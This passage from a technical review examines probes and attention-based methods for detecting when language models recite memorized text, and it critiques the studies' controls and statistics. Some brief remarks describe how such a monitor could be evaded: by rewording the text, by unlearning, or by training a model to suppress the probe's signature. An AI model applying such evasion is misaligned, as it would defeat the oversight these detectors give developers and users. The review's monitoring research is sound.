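| Novel | nothing | 32.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Novel | "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 65.7 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
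| Novel | five novel speeches | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Novel | five memorized speeches | 71.3 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Memorized | nothing | 79.9 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Memorized | five novel speeches | 73.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Memorized | five versions of it reworded with synonyms | 32.8 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Memorized, then reworded | five reworded versions | 12.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Without any added text, the layer-9 probe separates the two kinds of speech almost perfectly. The layer-3 probe separates them much less well, and still gives novel speeches an average score of 32. On the SlimPajama tokens, the layer-3 probe was nearly as accurate as the later ones, but part of that accuracy probably came from differences in genre, which the speeches don't have. The results with the Bible sentence support this explanation, since merely mentioning a famous source doubles a novel speech's score at layer 3 but has little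 effect by layer 15.

Five memorized speeches have a stronger effect, raising the score of a novel speech to 52 at layer 9 and 25 at layer 15, although the model's predictions hardly change. Slonski reports that the score typically drops to zero after the first 20 tokens. A monitor could still raise a false alarm at the start of an original poem if the user asked for some famous poems before it. Waiting 20 tokens would avoid this but would also delay every correct alarm.

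A memorized speech was harder to hide from the probe. Calling it "a random text" or naming the wrong source made no difference, and placing it in the middle of an unrelated book lowered the layer-15 score only to 90. In another test, Slonski put a full stop between every two words. The probe still clearly detected memorization, but the model continued the text less reliably. In the original text, it predicted "blood" after "tears and" with near certainty, but with a full stop inserted it split its probability evenly between "blood" and "sweat". A high score can therefore reflect recognition of a famous passage that the model can no longer recite reliably.

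When the speech and the five versions before it were all reworded, the score fell to 4 at layer 15. The model's loss was 1.26, compared with 1.7 for novel speeches treated the same way, so it was still drawing on some memory of the original. The probe would miss a close paraphrase like this. It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from rewording the speech itself, because placing the same five versions before the unchanged speech halved its score.

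### Copying from the prompt

Slonski attributes the halved score to the model switching from recalling the speech to copying it. Text copied from the prompt can look exactly like recitation, as in the repetition test that Cooper and colleagues ran on OLMo 2, but a monitor should treat the two differently. If a user pastes in a contract and asks for clause 4, the monitor shouldn't block the answer. A recitation detector that fired on every confident, fluent quotation would constantly raise false alarms in applications that work with documents.

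To copy a passage from the prompt, a model's attention heads must find where it appeared earlier. Slonski observed that many heads in early layers attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and that later heads attend to the token that came after each occurrence, which is the one to copy. If the passage is not in the prompt, the model has to rely on its weights to recall it.

Slonski's repetition probes, built the same way, also reached nearly 100% accuracy. They can detect inexact repeats, such as a web address that contains a blog post's title in lower case with hyphens. When Slonski scored memorized speeches with both probes, putting copies or reworded versions before the speech lowered the memorization score and raised the repetition score. At layer 15, the memorization and repetition scores were 98.6 and 2.5 with nothing before the speech, 47.2 and 44.6 after five reworded versions,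 and 40.8 and 100 after five exact copies.

Slonski calls this a tug-of-war between two mechanisms, but allows that it might be something else. Part of the opposition may come from the labels. The search for a labelling neuron counted repeated text as "not memorized", so it favoured a neuron that classifies repeated text as novel, and the probe learned to imitate that neuron. The model's loss doesn't depend on these labels, and it gives the tug-of-war reading some support. After the five reworded versions, the loss on the original speech rose from 0.15 to 0.92, as expected if the model had followed the altered wording earlier in the context instead of its memory.

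In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) altered activations in models answering questions from documents. They also found it easy to make a model copy from the prompt but harder to restore recall. This fits Slonski's impression that Pythia tends to repeat text rather than recall it when both are possible.

This makes the memorization score ambiguous for a monitor whenever the prompt contains related text. If a user pastes the first verse of a song, and the model repeats it and then continues with the second verse from memory, the memorization score should be low for the first verse and rise at the second, while the repetition score falls. Slonski did not test such a transition. The experiments suggest that a single threshold on the memorization score would work poorly, since a memorized speech preceded by five exact copies scores about 40, not far above the 25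 for a novel speech preceded by five famous ones.

### Predicting whether an answer came from the prompt

Brink and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer comes from the prompt or from the model's weights. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) had trained an earlier probe on prompts that contradicted facts the model had learned in training, for instance by placing a city in the wrong country, and took the model's answer as evidence of which source it had used. Brink and colleagues object that this confuses the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict between sources. They built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source is available at a time.

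The procedure starts with a Wikipedia passage and a name that occurs in it. Three differently worded prompts test whether the target model can produce the name without the passage. If any of them succeeds, the name counts as known, and GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage. The target model must then recall the name from its weights to complete a final cue such as "The river is called". If all three prompts fail, the name counts as unknown and stays in the passage, where the model has to read it. GPT-4o mini then removes some other name, so that signs of editing don't reveal the label. This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

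Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of a probe's F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's examples that the probe finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Probe | First token of the answer | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
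| Linear, weighted average of layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Two-layer, weighted average of layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Known names tend to be more famous than unknown ones, so the wording of a passage can be a clue to the label. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. The probes clearly use more than the wording, although it may account for some of their success.

The linear probe did better than the two-layer probe on a harder test. Brink and colleagues paired each question with an unrelated paragraph that happened to contain the correct answer, so that a probe relying on the presence of the name in the prompt would go wrong. For Llama, accuracy fell to 0.724 for the linear probe and to 0.541, close to chance, for the two-layer probe. The two-layer probe was thus 18 points less accurate than the linear one, after being about one point more accurate on AttriWiki. Some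 predictions counted as errors may have been correct, because Brink and colleagues did not verify that the paragraphs were irrelevant, and a model might copy a name even from an irrelevant paragraph.

The linear probe also reached accuracies of 0.92 to above 0.99 on two other sets of questions. In one set every question came with a passage containing the answer, and in the other no question had a passage, so a probe that only detected the presence of a passage could have scored just as well. Brink and colleagues ruled out that shortcut by adding random passages to questions the model could already answer. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from the weights. On the contradictory prompts of the earlier study it scored between 0.77 and 0.81 without retraining, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe, but it did badly on topics that were rare in its training data,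 such as which company owns a product.

Each new model needs its own probe, but adding one is inexpensive. Adding Qwen cost $2.33 in calls to GPT-4o mini. The whole process took about ten hours on one GPU for each model, including less than a minute to train a linear probe.

A recitation monitor could use such a probe to discard alarms on text that the model had copied from the prompt. It could not rely on the probe alone, because an answer that comes from the weights may be either recited or new, and because AttriWiki's answers are single names rather than passages. Brink and colleagues say that their method struggles where there is no clear name to read from.

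The hardest case is a text that is in both the prompt and the training data. When a model could have used either source, the probe attributed 87.1% of its answers to the prompt, but no one knows the correct figure. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) study this case for models that answer from retrieved documents. They compare a model's hidden states with and without the document, and find differences between documents that were in its training data and documents that were not. Most of their evidence comes from WikiMIA, the benchmark with time cues, and the difference collapsed on another benchmark. They state that even where the difference holds up, it does not establish which source the model used for a particular output.

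## Whether a probe reads memorization or only recognises particular texts

Researchers often train recitation probes on a handful of famous texts, and a probe can then score perfectly just by recognising the words. Suppose a researcher places the opening of the MIT software licence after 24 different neutral sentences, does the same with a paraphrase of it, and records the hidden state at the last token each time. Within each group, all 24 vectors come from the same passage. A linear probe can therefore separate the groups using any difference in the hidden states caused by the wording, and it would do so just as well if the model had memorized neither text.

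Rupa and Andy ran into this problem when they trained eight very small transformers, each on one made-up secret, and then edited each model to make it forget. The edit worked on four models, but the probe scored 1.000 on all eight. They concede that it could hardly have scored lower, since each model held only one memorized text.

### Testing the probe on a text it has not seen

Their remedy is a *leave-one-out test*, which uses memorized openings (M), a paraphrase of each in the same style (C), and a second, freer paraphrase of each (D). The D version of the MIT licence begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". The researcher sets aside one memorized text and its C paraphrase, trains a linear probe to tell the rest of M from the rest of C, and then uses the probe to classify the held-out pair in each of the 24 contexts. This is repeated for every pair, and the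 average accuracy is acc(M, C). A probe that has only learned the wording of its training texts will fail, unless the held-out text shares some of that wording.

The same procedure on C and D gives a baseline. The model has memorized neither set, so any accuracy above 0.5 must come from ordinary differences between the texts. The *memorization-specific gap* at layer d is

g_d = acc_d(M, C) − acc_d(C, D)

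Rupa and Andy used eight texts for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. At layer six, the probe made no mistakes on six of the held-out pairs, one mistake in 48 on the header of the GPL licence, and two in 48 on a Creative Commons notice. Its average accuracy was 0.992, compared with 0.455 on the two sets of paraphrases, so g_6 = 0.992 − 0.455 = +0.537.

| Layer | Memorized against paraphrase | Paraphrase against paraphrase | Gap |
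|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (token vectors only) | 0.563 | 0.500 | +0.063 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.533 | +0.116 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | +0.307 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.503 | +0.291 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | +0.430 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.488 | +0.403 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | +0.537 |

The mean over layers one to six is +0.347. The mean gap was +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and +0.297 for Mistral-7B. The probe therefore detects something that several memorized texts share. But the pools are tiny (five pairs for Mistral-7B) and consist mostly of licences, web boilerplate and standard lines of code. The model also receives these texts as input in the test rather than generating them.

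Subtracting the baseline inflates the gap when the baseline is below chance. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed +0.5 when the baseline is at chance. On a stricter pool of seven texts, Pythia-70M had a gap of +0.643 at layer four. The baseline there must have been 0.357 or lower, so at least 0.143 of the gap comes from the probe doing worse than chance on the paraphrases.

Leave-one-out testing can push scores below chance. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, 2024) ran logistic regression on purely random data and got an average AUROC of 0.23, because removing an example of one class leaves the other class with a larger share of the training set. Rupa and Andy hold out one text from each class at a time, which keeps the classes balanced and should prevent this. Their low baseline is more likely to be noise, which is to be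 expected with seven texts.

In pools this small, a single text can change the result a lot. The stricter pool leaves out only one of the eight texts, the line that marks a file as a Python script, and the gap at layer six falls from +0.537 to +0.241. In GPT-2 Medium, dropping the BSD licence halves the mean gap to +0.095. Rupa and Andy give a narrow confidence interval for GPT-2 Medium, +0.184 to +0.196, but it comes from resampling the neutral sentences that precede the texts, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with other texts.

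A pool of 30 passages gives firmer results. Rupa and Andy sampled 4,000 documents from the Pile, the public dataset behind the Pythia models, and counted how often Pythia-70M's first choice was the true next token. The 30 highest-scoring documents, which averaged 98% of tokens correct, became the memorized set. The controls were documents from the bottom of the ranking, matched by source, with about 35% correct. The gap peaked at +0.413 at layer three and stayed between +0.362 and +0.459 when they left out any one passage.

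The passages came from the Pile, so they were in the training data, but this doesn't prove that the model memorized them. Of the 30 passages, 28 came from GitHub, and a model can predict much code without having memorized it.

### What an untrained network scores

Rupa and Andy also ran the test on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorized anything. Its mean gap on the pool of seven texts was +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model, so almost three-fifths of the average effect appears without any training.

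An untrained network can do this because it gives every token its own random vector, and its attention heads blend the vectors of earlier tokens into the last hidden state. If the memorized licences share words that their paraphrases avoid, the blend will differ consistently between the two, and a probe can use that difference on a new licence. The baseline wouldn't remove this difference, because the two sets of paraphrases need not differ consistently from each other.

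A classifier with no access to any model can use the same kind of cue. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) introduced such text-only classifiers as a check on membership inference. On WikiMIA, the benchmark with time cues, *Leak It* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.970 for a classifier that uses only which words a document contains. Even on a benchmark without a time difference between the groups, the same kind of classifier reached 0.646. A recitation probe has to beat such a baseline before anyone can conclude that it detects memorization.

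*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a probe by what the trained model adds to untrained copies of itself. In one of its experiments, linear probes on BERT, an older language model, classified the sentiment of film reviews far better than random guessing at every layer. None of the layers differed significantly from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The paper computes the p-value as

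p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random models. Rupa and Andy report one untrained model, and with B = 1 the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

They do compare their results with shuffled labels. In four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the mean gap was 5 to 8 standard deviations above the shuffled result. The reasoning resembles that of *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which gives probes a task that only the probe can learn. Barez and colleagues describe its measure, *selectivity*, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels. But shuffling labels is a weak test here, because the untrained network's +0.188 would also be about four standard deviations above chance, given that the shuffled results had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05.

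The layer at which the gap occurs is better evidence for memorization. In the untrained network, the gap peaks at +0.327 at layer one and is gone by layer six (−0.042), while in the trained model it peaks at layer four and is still +0.241 at layer six. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deeper layers, which seems right. This also means that the averages over all layers overstate the finding.

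Two further controls gave mixed results. Rupa and Andy applied the probe from layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium to 19 legal passages the model had not memorized. It classified 14.9% of them as memorized, against 93.9% for a probe on the token vectors, so the deeper probe detects more than legal language (though 14.9% would be a very high false-alarm rate for a monitor). The other control used 12 pairs of memorized and unmemorized continuations for Pythia-70M, each pair sharing the same prefix and the same mix of tokens. Accuracy on held-out pairs was only 0.59 to 0.73. Some signal remains when vocabulary can't help, but much of the near-perfect score on the licences probably depends on vocabulary.

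None of these controls separates memorization from confidence. Rupa and Andy counted a text as memorized by Pythia-70M if its average log-probability per token was above −2, and accepted a paraphrase as a control if its average was below −3, so output probability alone would separate the two sets perfectly. Subtracting the score on C and D doesn't help, because the model assigns low probability to both sets of paraphrases. The probe may therefore track how well the model is predicting, as some of the activations that Slonski examined did. The threshold for memorization is also lenient. The BSD licence passed with an average of −1.99, or a typical probability of 0.14 per token, and a model with such low confidence would probably make errors when reciting it.

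Researchers who control what a model learns can rule out more of these explanations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about them in six stages. A linear probe then distinguished first-stage strings from last-stage strings with more than 90% accuracy on strings it had not trained on. On a model without the fine-tuning, its accuracy was 50%, which is chance, as expected when the text contains no clue. The result also held when the researchers balanced the groups for loss and confidence.

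Their probe detects how recently the model learned about a name, so the result does not apply to recitation, but the design could. Wei and colleagues inserted passages at random into the training data of their Hubble models. These passages would allow a leave-one-out test in which text cues that do not depend on training average out. The partner model, trained without the passages, would be a closer control than a model with random weights.

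### Removing the direction the probe reads

Even if a probe reads memorization, the model might not use the same information to recite. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing this by removing the information from the hidden states and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), a full test also checks that removing an equal amount of random information does less damage, and that putting the information back restores performance.

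Removing what a linear probe reads takes one line of algebra. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

which has no component along ŵ and is otherwise unchanged. Rupa and Andy did this at layer four of Pythia-70M while the model read the seven memorized texts. The gap at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161. The log-probability of the memorized texts hardly moved, and no text lost more than 0.116 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). A loss of 0.116 nats multiplies the typical token's probability by 0.89. For the MIT licence, that would mean a fall from about 0.54 to 0.48 at worst.

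The measurement covers probabilities, not generated text, but a change this small would leave most of the model's most likely next tokens unchanged. In a related test, shifting the hidden states along the probe direction harmed recall about as much as shifting them along a random direction, at strengths that left the model otherwise intact. The model apparently does not depend on the direction that best reveals memorized text when it produces that text.

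This shows that recall does not require this direction at this layer, but it leaves open whether the model uses the same information elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how a component can contribute to an output without being necessary for it. Two components A and B each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, yet each is enough to produce the output. Something similar may happen in Pythia-70M. In another run of the experiment, the gap collapsed at layer four as before but returned to full strength by layer six, so the later layers had rebuilt the signature from what remained in the residual stream.

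Zhang, Shang and Li make a similar separation in their method for suppressing recitation, which finds one direction for recognising a state and another for changing the output. They reason that the two directions may differ because recognition depends on how activations are distributed, while the effect of a change depends on how the output responds to it.

A detector can rely on any signature that reliably accompanies recitation, even one that doesn't cause it. But if the model can recite without the signature, the signature may stop accompanying recitation when the prompt changes or a developer fine-tunes the model. Training a model to keep the probe's score low might hide recitation from the probe without preventing it. The signature can also appear when the model no longer recites reliably, as in Slonski's test with inserted full stops.

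### Silenced texts and reversed probes

Unlearning is further training to make a model stop producing particular content. It gives the clearest cases of a model that shows the signature of memorization without reciting the text. Rupa and Andy applied five published unlearning methods to a toy transformer that had memorized a secret. The probe scored 1.000 after all five, even though four had made the secret very improbable. The fifth, gradient ascent, left the secret's probability at 1.0.

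Two of the five methods, gradient ascent and RMU, also broke the model, raising its perplexity above 380. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better, and guessing uniformly among the toy model's 43 characters would give a perplexity of 43. The other three methods raised it from 1.39 to between 3.9 and 4.8. These three are the cases that matter, because the model still worked, no longer produced the secret, and kept the signature.

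In another experiment, Rupa and Andy removed the secrets by training the memorizing model to copy the predictions of a second network, which had never seen a fixed continuation for any of nine prefixes. Recall fell by a factor of about 10,000. At layer three, the leave-one-out probe still had an accuracy of 0.922 on the retrained model, compared with 0.589 on the network it had learned to imitate. The accuracy of a probe on hidden states can therefore differ greatly between two models with similar outputs.

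Larger tests give some support for this. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small text decoder on the hidden states of each layer of models after unlearning, and tried to recover the forgotten answers. Across three standard benchmarks, it found that the unlearning methods mostly kept the content from reaching the output without erasing it from the hidden states. The decoder may supply part of an answer itself, so the strength of this evidence depends on its comparison with models that never saw the content.

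A signature that persists after unlearning helps an auditor check whether a model has really forgotten a text, but it causes false alarms in a monitor. If a developer makes a model unlearn a set of song lyrics, for example, the probe might still fire whenever a user quotes the first line, although the model would no longer continue it. Checking the output probabilities as well should catch many of these cases, because the model now gives the unlearned text low probability.

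Rupa and Andy also designed an edit that targets the signature directly. *Probe-geometry alignment* fine-tunes the model to bring memorized texts and their paraphrases together along the probe's direction at each layer, and it refits the probe regularly as the model changes. After this edit, the leave-one-out probe on Pythia-70M had an accuracy of 0.107 at layer six. One version of the paper's abstract treats such below-chance scores as successful removal. But a probe that is wrong 89% of the time contains as much information as one that is right 89% of the time, since anyone can reverse its answers. Rupa and Andy therefore also report a corrected accuracy,

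acc± = max(acc, 1 − acc)

which is 0.893 in this case. By that measure the edit had reversed the probe and left the two classes nearly as separable as before. On Mistral-7B the raw accuracy was 0.417 and the corrected one 0.583, much closer to real removal.

The corrected accuracy can never fall below 0.5, because a probe that gets most texts wrong is scored as if it had got most of them right. A probe that guesses at random on seven texts therefore has an expected corrected accuracy of 0.656. If the researcher also picks the best layer, one shuffled-label trial in twenty reaches about 0.929. The 0.893 comes from a layer fixed in advance and averages four training runs, so the comparison isn't exact, but with only seven texts it is not overwhelming evidence that the classes stayed separable.

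The leave-one-out test may also have produced part of the reversal. Suppose the edit makes the signed distances between memorized texts and their paraphrases, measured along the probe's direction, add up to zero over the whole pool. When the tester holds out text i, whose distance is δ_i, the remaining distances add up to −δ_i. A probe trained on the remaining texts then points the wrong way for text i. This bias is related to the one Austin and colleagues describe, and balanced classes don't prevent it. Reversing the probe's answers would then work on the texts used in the edit, but not necessarily on other memorized texts. Testing the edited model on memorized texts that weren't used in the edit would show which explanation is right.

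## Attention concentration and entropy

Attention weights contain much less information than the hidden states that probes use, but they might still reveal recitation. If a model recalls a passage by looking up a few distinctive words, its heads might concentrate their weight more during recitation than during other writing, which a detector could measure from the weights alone. The evidence is indirect, because no published study appears to report an AUROC or false-alarm rate for attention entropy as a detector of recitation.

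### Computing attention entropy

For one head at position t, attention entropy is

H(t) = −Σ A(t,i) log₂ A(t,i)

with the sum running over all positions i up to t. Suppose the head can attend to eight tokens. If it gives each a weight of 1/8, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it puts 0.9 on one token and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other seven, the entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 70, or about 0.75 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens the head is using, which is 8 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. The entropy of the next-token distribution, which *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* found to be lower on memorized text, is a different quantity.

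The highest possible attention entropy at position t is log₂ t, which is 3 bits at position 8 and 10 bits at position 1,024, so raw values tend to rise as a text goes on. Dividing by log₂ t keeps the value between 0 and 1 but doesn't fully correct for position. For example, a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.75 bits at position 8 and 1.47 bits at position 1,024. Its normalised entropy is 0.25 at position 8 and 0.15 at position 1,024, so it appears less concentrated at the later position by the raw measure but more concentrated by the normalised one. Comparing memorized and novel text at the same position is safer.

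A detector also has to combine values from hundreds of heads, and the result depends on whether it averages before or after computing the entropy. Suppose one head puts all its weight on one token and a second head puts all its weight on another. Each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. But if the detector averages the weights first, the entropy is 1 bit. The second method therefore measures agreement between heads as well as concentration.

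Averaging entropy across heads can hide changes in individual heads. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measured 100 heads in a model that runs the same layers several times. Two had an entropy below 1 and seven had one above 4, and individual heads stayed similarly focused or diffuse from one pass to the next. If recitation lowered the entropy of a single head by one bit, the average over all 100 would fall by only 0.01 bits. A classifier can instead take each head's entropy as a separate feature, or use the attention weights themselves, as the convolutional networks in *Guess or Recall?* (2025) do. Both options increase the number of inputs and therefore the risk of overfitting.

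### Why recitation might concentrate attention

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon, et al., 2024) studied 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, could continue verbatim for 50 tokens. Changing a single distinctive token in the prompt could disrupt the recitation. In a newsletter sign-up text, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt reduced the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5.

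One attention head in a low layer put most of its weight on rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe", and its weights had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. If so, some heads should concentrate on those words during recitation. But the correlation was measured on paragraphs in general, most of which the model had not memorized, so this head seems to attend to rare words whether or not the model is reciting.

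The concentration may also vary within a passage. Huang and colleagues replaced hidden states in the prompt with states from random text, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorized token. Only some tokens depended on the prompt that triggered the recitation, while others depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one.

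Attention can also concentrate for reasons other than recitation, such as copying from the prompt. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that when GPT-2 was given the same list of ten nouns twice, its loss on the second list was 3% of its loss on the first. When researchers scrambled the weights that produce queries and keys, it was 90%. Copying could therefore lower attention entropy as much as recitation does, and a monitor would need something like Slonski's repetition probe to distinguish them.

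Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token of the context when there is nothing useful to retrieve. The head with 0.9 on one of eight tokens could be one of these. If so, leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights would raise its entropy from 0.75 to 2.81 bits. This correction might discard part of the signal, though, because *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, cites earlier work in which the first tokens of the context triggered the strongest recall.

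Formulaic text is harder to rule out as a cause of concentrated attention. Huang and colleagues examined sequences that Pythia-6.9B completed exactly even though they were rare in its training data. They classed 54% as templates, whose variable parts, such as the name of a function in computer code, were usually in the prompt. Another 17% continued a pattern, such as a numbered list. To complete either kind, a model has to look up particular earlier tokens, so its attention heads may concentrate sharply even when it has not memorized the text.

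### Memorized and other text compared

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares 20,000 sequences memorized by Pythia-2.8B and about 5,000 memorized by GPT-2 XL with equal numbers that the models did not complete exactly. For each group, it measures the average attention entropy per head, how often a head puts more than 0.95 of its weight on a single token (which the paper calls saturation), and the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely next tokens.

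| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, memorized | Pythia-2.8B, other | GPT-2 XL, memorized | GPT-2 XL, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy per head | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Saturated cases per head | 22,400 | 15,990 | 33,845 | 19,185 |
| Gap between top two next tokens | 8.79 | 2.01 | 7.68 | 2.02 |

Entropy was only 6% lower on memorized text in Pythia and 2% lower in GPT-2 XL, but saturation was 40% and 76% more common, respectively. Counting cases of saturation may therefore detect memorized text better than average entropy, because averaging can obscure occasional sharp peaks. Saturated heads also favoured the same token more often on memorized text, so averaging the weights across heads before computing entropy might widen the entropy difference.

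Without the spread across sequences, these group averages don't show how well a threshold would separate the groups. The comparison texts are sequences the model failed to complete, not matched controls, so they are probably less predictable than the memorized text. The last row of the table supports this, since the gap between the top two tokens was about four times as large on memorized text. The model's confidence alone would separate the groups well, and the difference in attention may reflect only predictability. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work.

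*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) detects memorized images partly by computing attention entropy over a group of special prompt tokens. The paper finds that this entropy falls more slowly during generation when the image is memorized, so low entropy does not always indicate memorization.

### memTrace

In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) tested attention features on a related task, classifying texts by whether they were in a model's training data. Their method, memTrace, runs a text through the model, computes features from the hidden states and attention weights (2,085 features for Pythia-1B), and passes them to a random forest. The forest combines the votes of a set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of thresholds to the features.

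| Group | Number | What the features measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 705 | entropy, the largest weight, the weight on the previous token, the average distance to the attended tokens |
| Prediction confidence | 650 | how certain the next-token prediction is at different layers |
| Layer transitions | 431 | how far, and in what direction, hidden states move from one layer to the next |
| Other | 299 | the share of near-zero activations, how much each new token shifts the average hidden state, the similarity of the first and last tokens |

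memTrace computes attention entropy for each head separately and also from the weights averaged over heads, and then averages over positions. It includes layer transitions because a model might process familiar text by a shortcut, with smaller changes between layers. The measure for token t is the distance ‖h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)‖ between its hidden states in adjacent layers.

The main benchmark, MIMIR, has 1,000 texts per subject area from the training portion of the Pile and 1,000 from its test portion, so the two groups do not differ in date. Makhija and colleagues also used WikiMIA, BookMIA (excerpts from books) and two other datasets, and tested seven models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The AUROC scores below are for Pythia-1B. The last column gives the best score among the nine other methods tested, including perplexity, an output-probability baseline.

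| Texts | memTrace | Perplexity | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (MIMIR) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| PubMed Central (MIMIR) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Hacker News (MIMIR) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GitHub (MIMIR) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| WikiMIA | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| BookMIA | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

In the first three rows, memTrace scores far above chance, while every other method scores close to it. One possible reason is that memTrace learns from labelled examples, so it can exploit incidental differences between the two sets of texts, which perplexity cannot do. MIA-Tuner, which trains the model itself to recognise its training data, could also have exploited them, but it scored only 0.48 to 0.53 on these three sets, which makes an obvious text cue less likely. Makhija and colleagues do not report results for a classifier given only the words, or for an untrained copy of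 the model. Their entropy formula also has no correction for length, so its values would reflect any difference in length between the groups.

Prediction confidence was the most important group of features on every dataset except GitHub, where attention came first. On the other datasets, attention ranked second and layer transitions third. Some heads had lower entropy and a larger maximum attention weight on training texts, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. But the ranking covers whole groups of features, and there are no scores for a classifier that uses only attention features. Features from the middle layers worked better than those from the last layer.

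The memTrace classifier missed most training texts once their wording had been slightly changed. Makhija and colleagues tested it on versions in which another language model had replaced about 15% of the words. For Pythia-1B, memTrace identified only 14.6% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 12.9% of the altered PubMed texts as coming from training texts. The classifier seems to depend on exact wording, although the replaced words may also have made the texts read unnaturally.

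memTrace's features carry over to recitation more readily than its scores do. A monitor could compute most of them during generation. The scores come from finished texts that the model was reading, with features pooled over as many as 512 tokens (1,024 for BookMIA), so they do not show whether a short recitation inside a longer answer would stand out. The labels are also different. A model memorizes only a small part of its training data, so memTrace learned mostly from texts that the model could not recite. The difference might be larger for passages that the model saw hundreds of times, but the study did not test this.

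The GitHub results show how the two kinds of label can conflict. For Pythia-1B, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84 when Makhija and colleagues kept only non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-token sequences with the training data. A new program that begins with a standard licence counts as a non-member, so flagging it is an error for memTrace. But a recitation monitor should flag the licence if the model generates it from memory.

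### Attention features on generated text

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses only attention to detect whether a text was in the training data. One of its measures is the divergence of a head's weights from uniform weights over T tokens. This equals log T − H, so for a fixed length it contains the same information as the entropy H. In OPT-6.7B, the divergence was higher for training texts at every layer, though in some layers only slightly. The classifier uses either changes in attention between layers or changes caused by deleting tokens, replacing tokens or adding unrelated text in front. On Wikipedia texts from MIMIR, with Pythia-6.9B, the between-layer features gave an AUROC of 0.61 and the features based on altered text gave 0.73. memTrace scored 0.89 on its version of the same set, so attention may account for only part of memTrace's success.

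Zaree and colleagues also applied their classifier to text that a model had generated. They prompted GPT-2 with 14,000 short openings from web pages and compared each continuation with the original page using ROUGE-L. The classifier's scores correlated with this overlap at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best score based on output probabilities. Both correlations cover only the 1,000 continuations most similar to their originals and the 1,000 least similar, and leaving out the middle usually raises a correlation. One of the two successful examples they show is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could partly produce without having memorized any one page. The method has to run altered copies of the finished text through the model, so it is better suited to auditing outputs than to stopping them during generation.

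### Disabling attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested whether recitation depends on attention heads by disabling them one layer at a time. They "short-circuited" a layer by replacing its attention weights with the identity matrix, so that each token attended only to itself. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, using 15,000 memorized sequences for each family.

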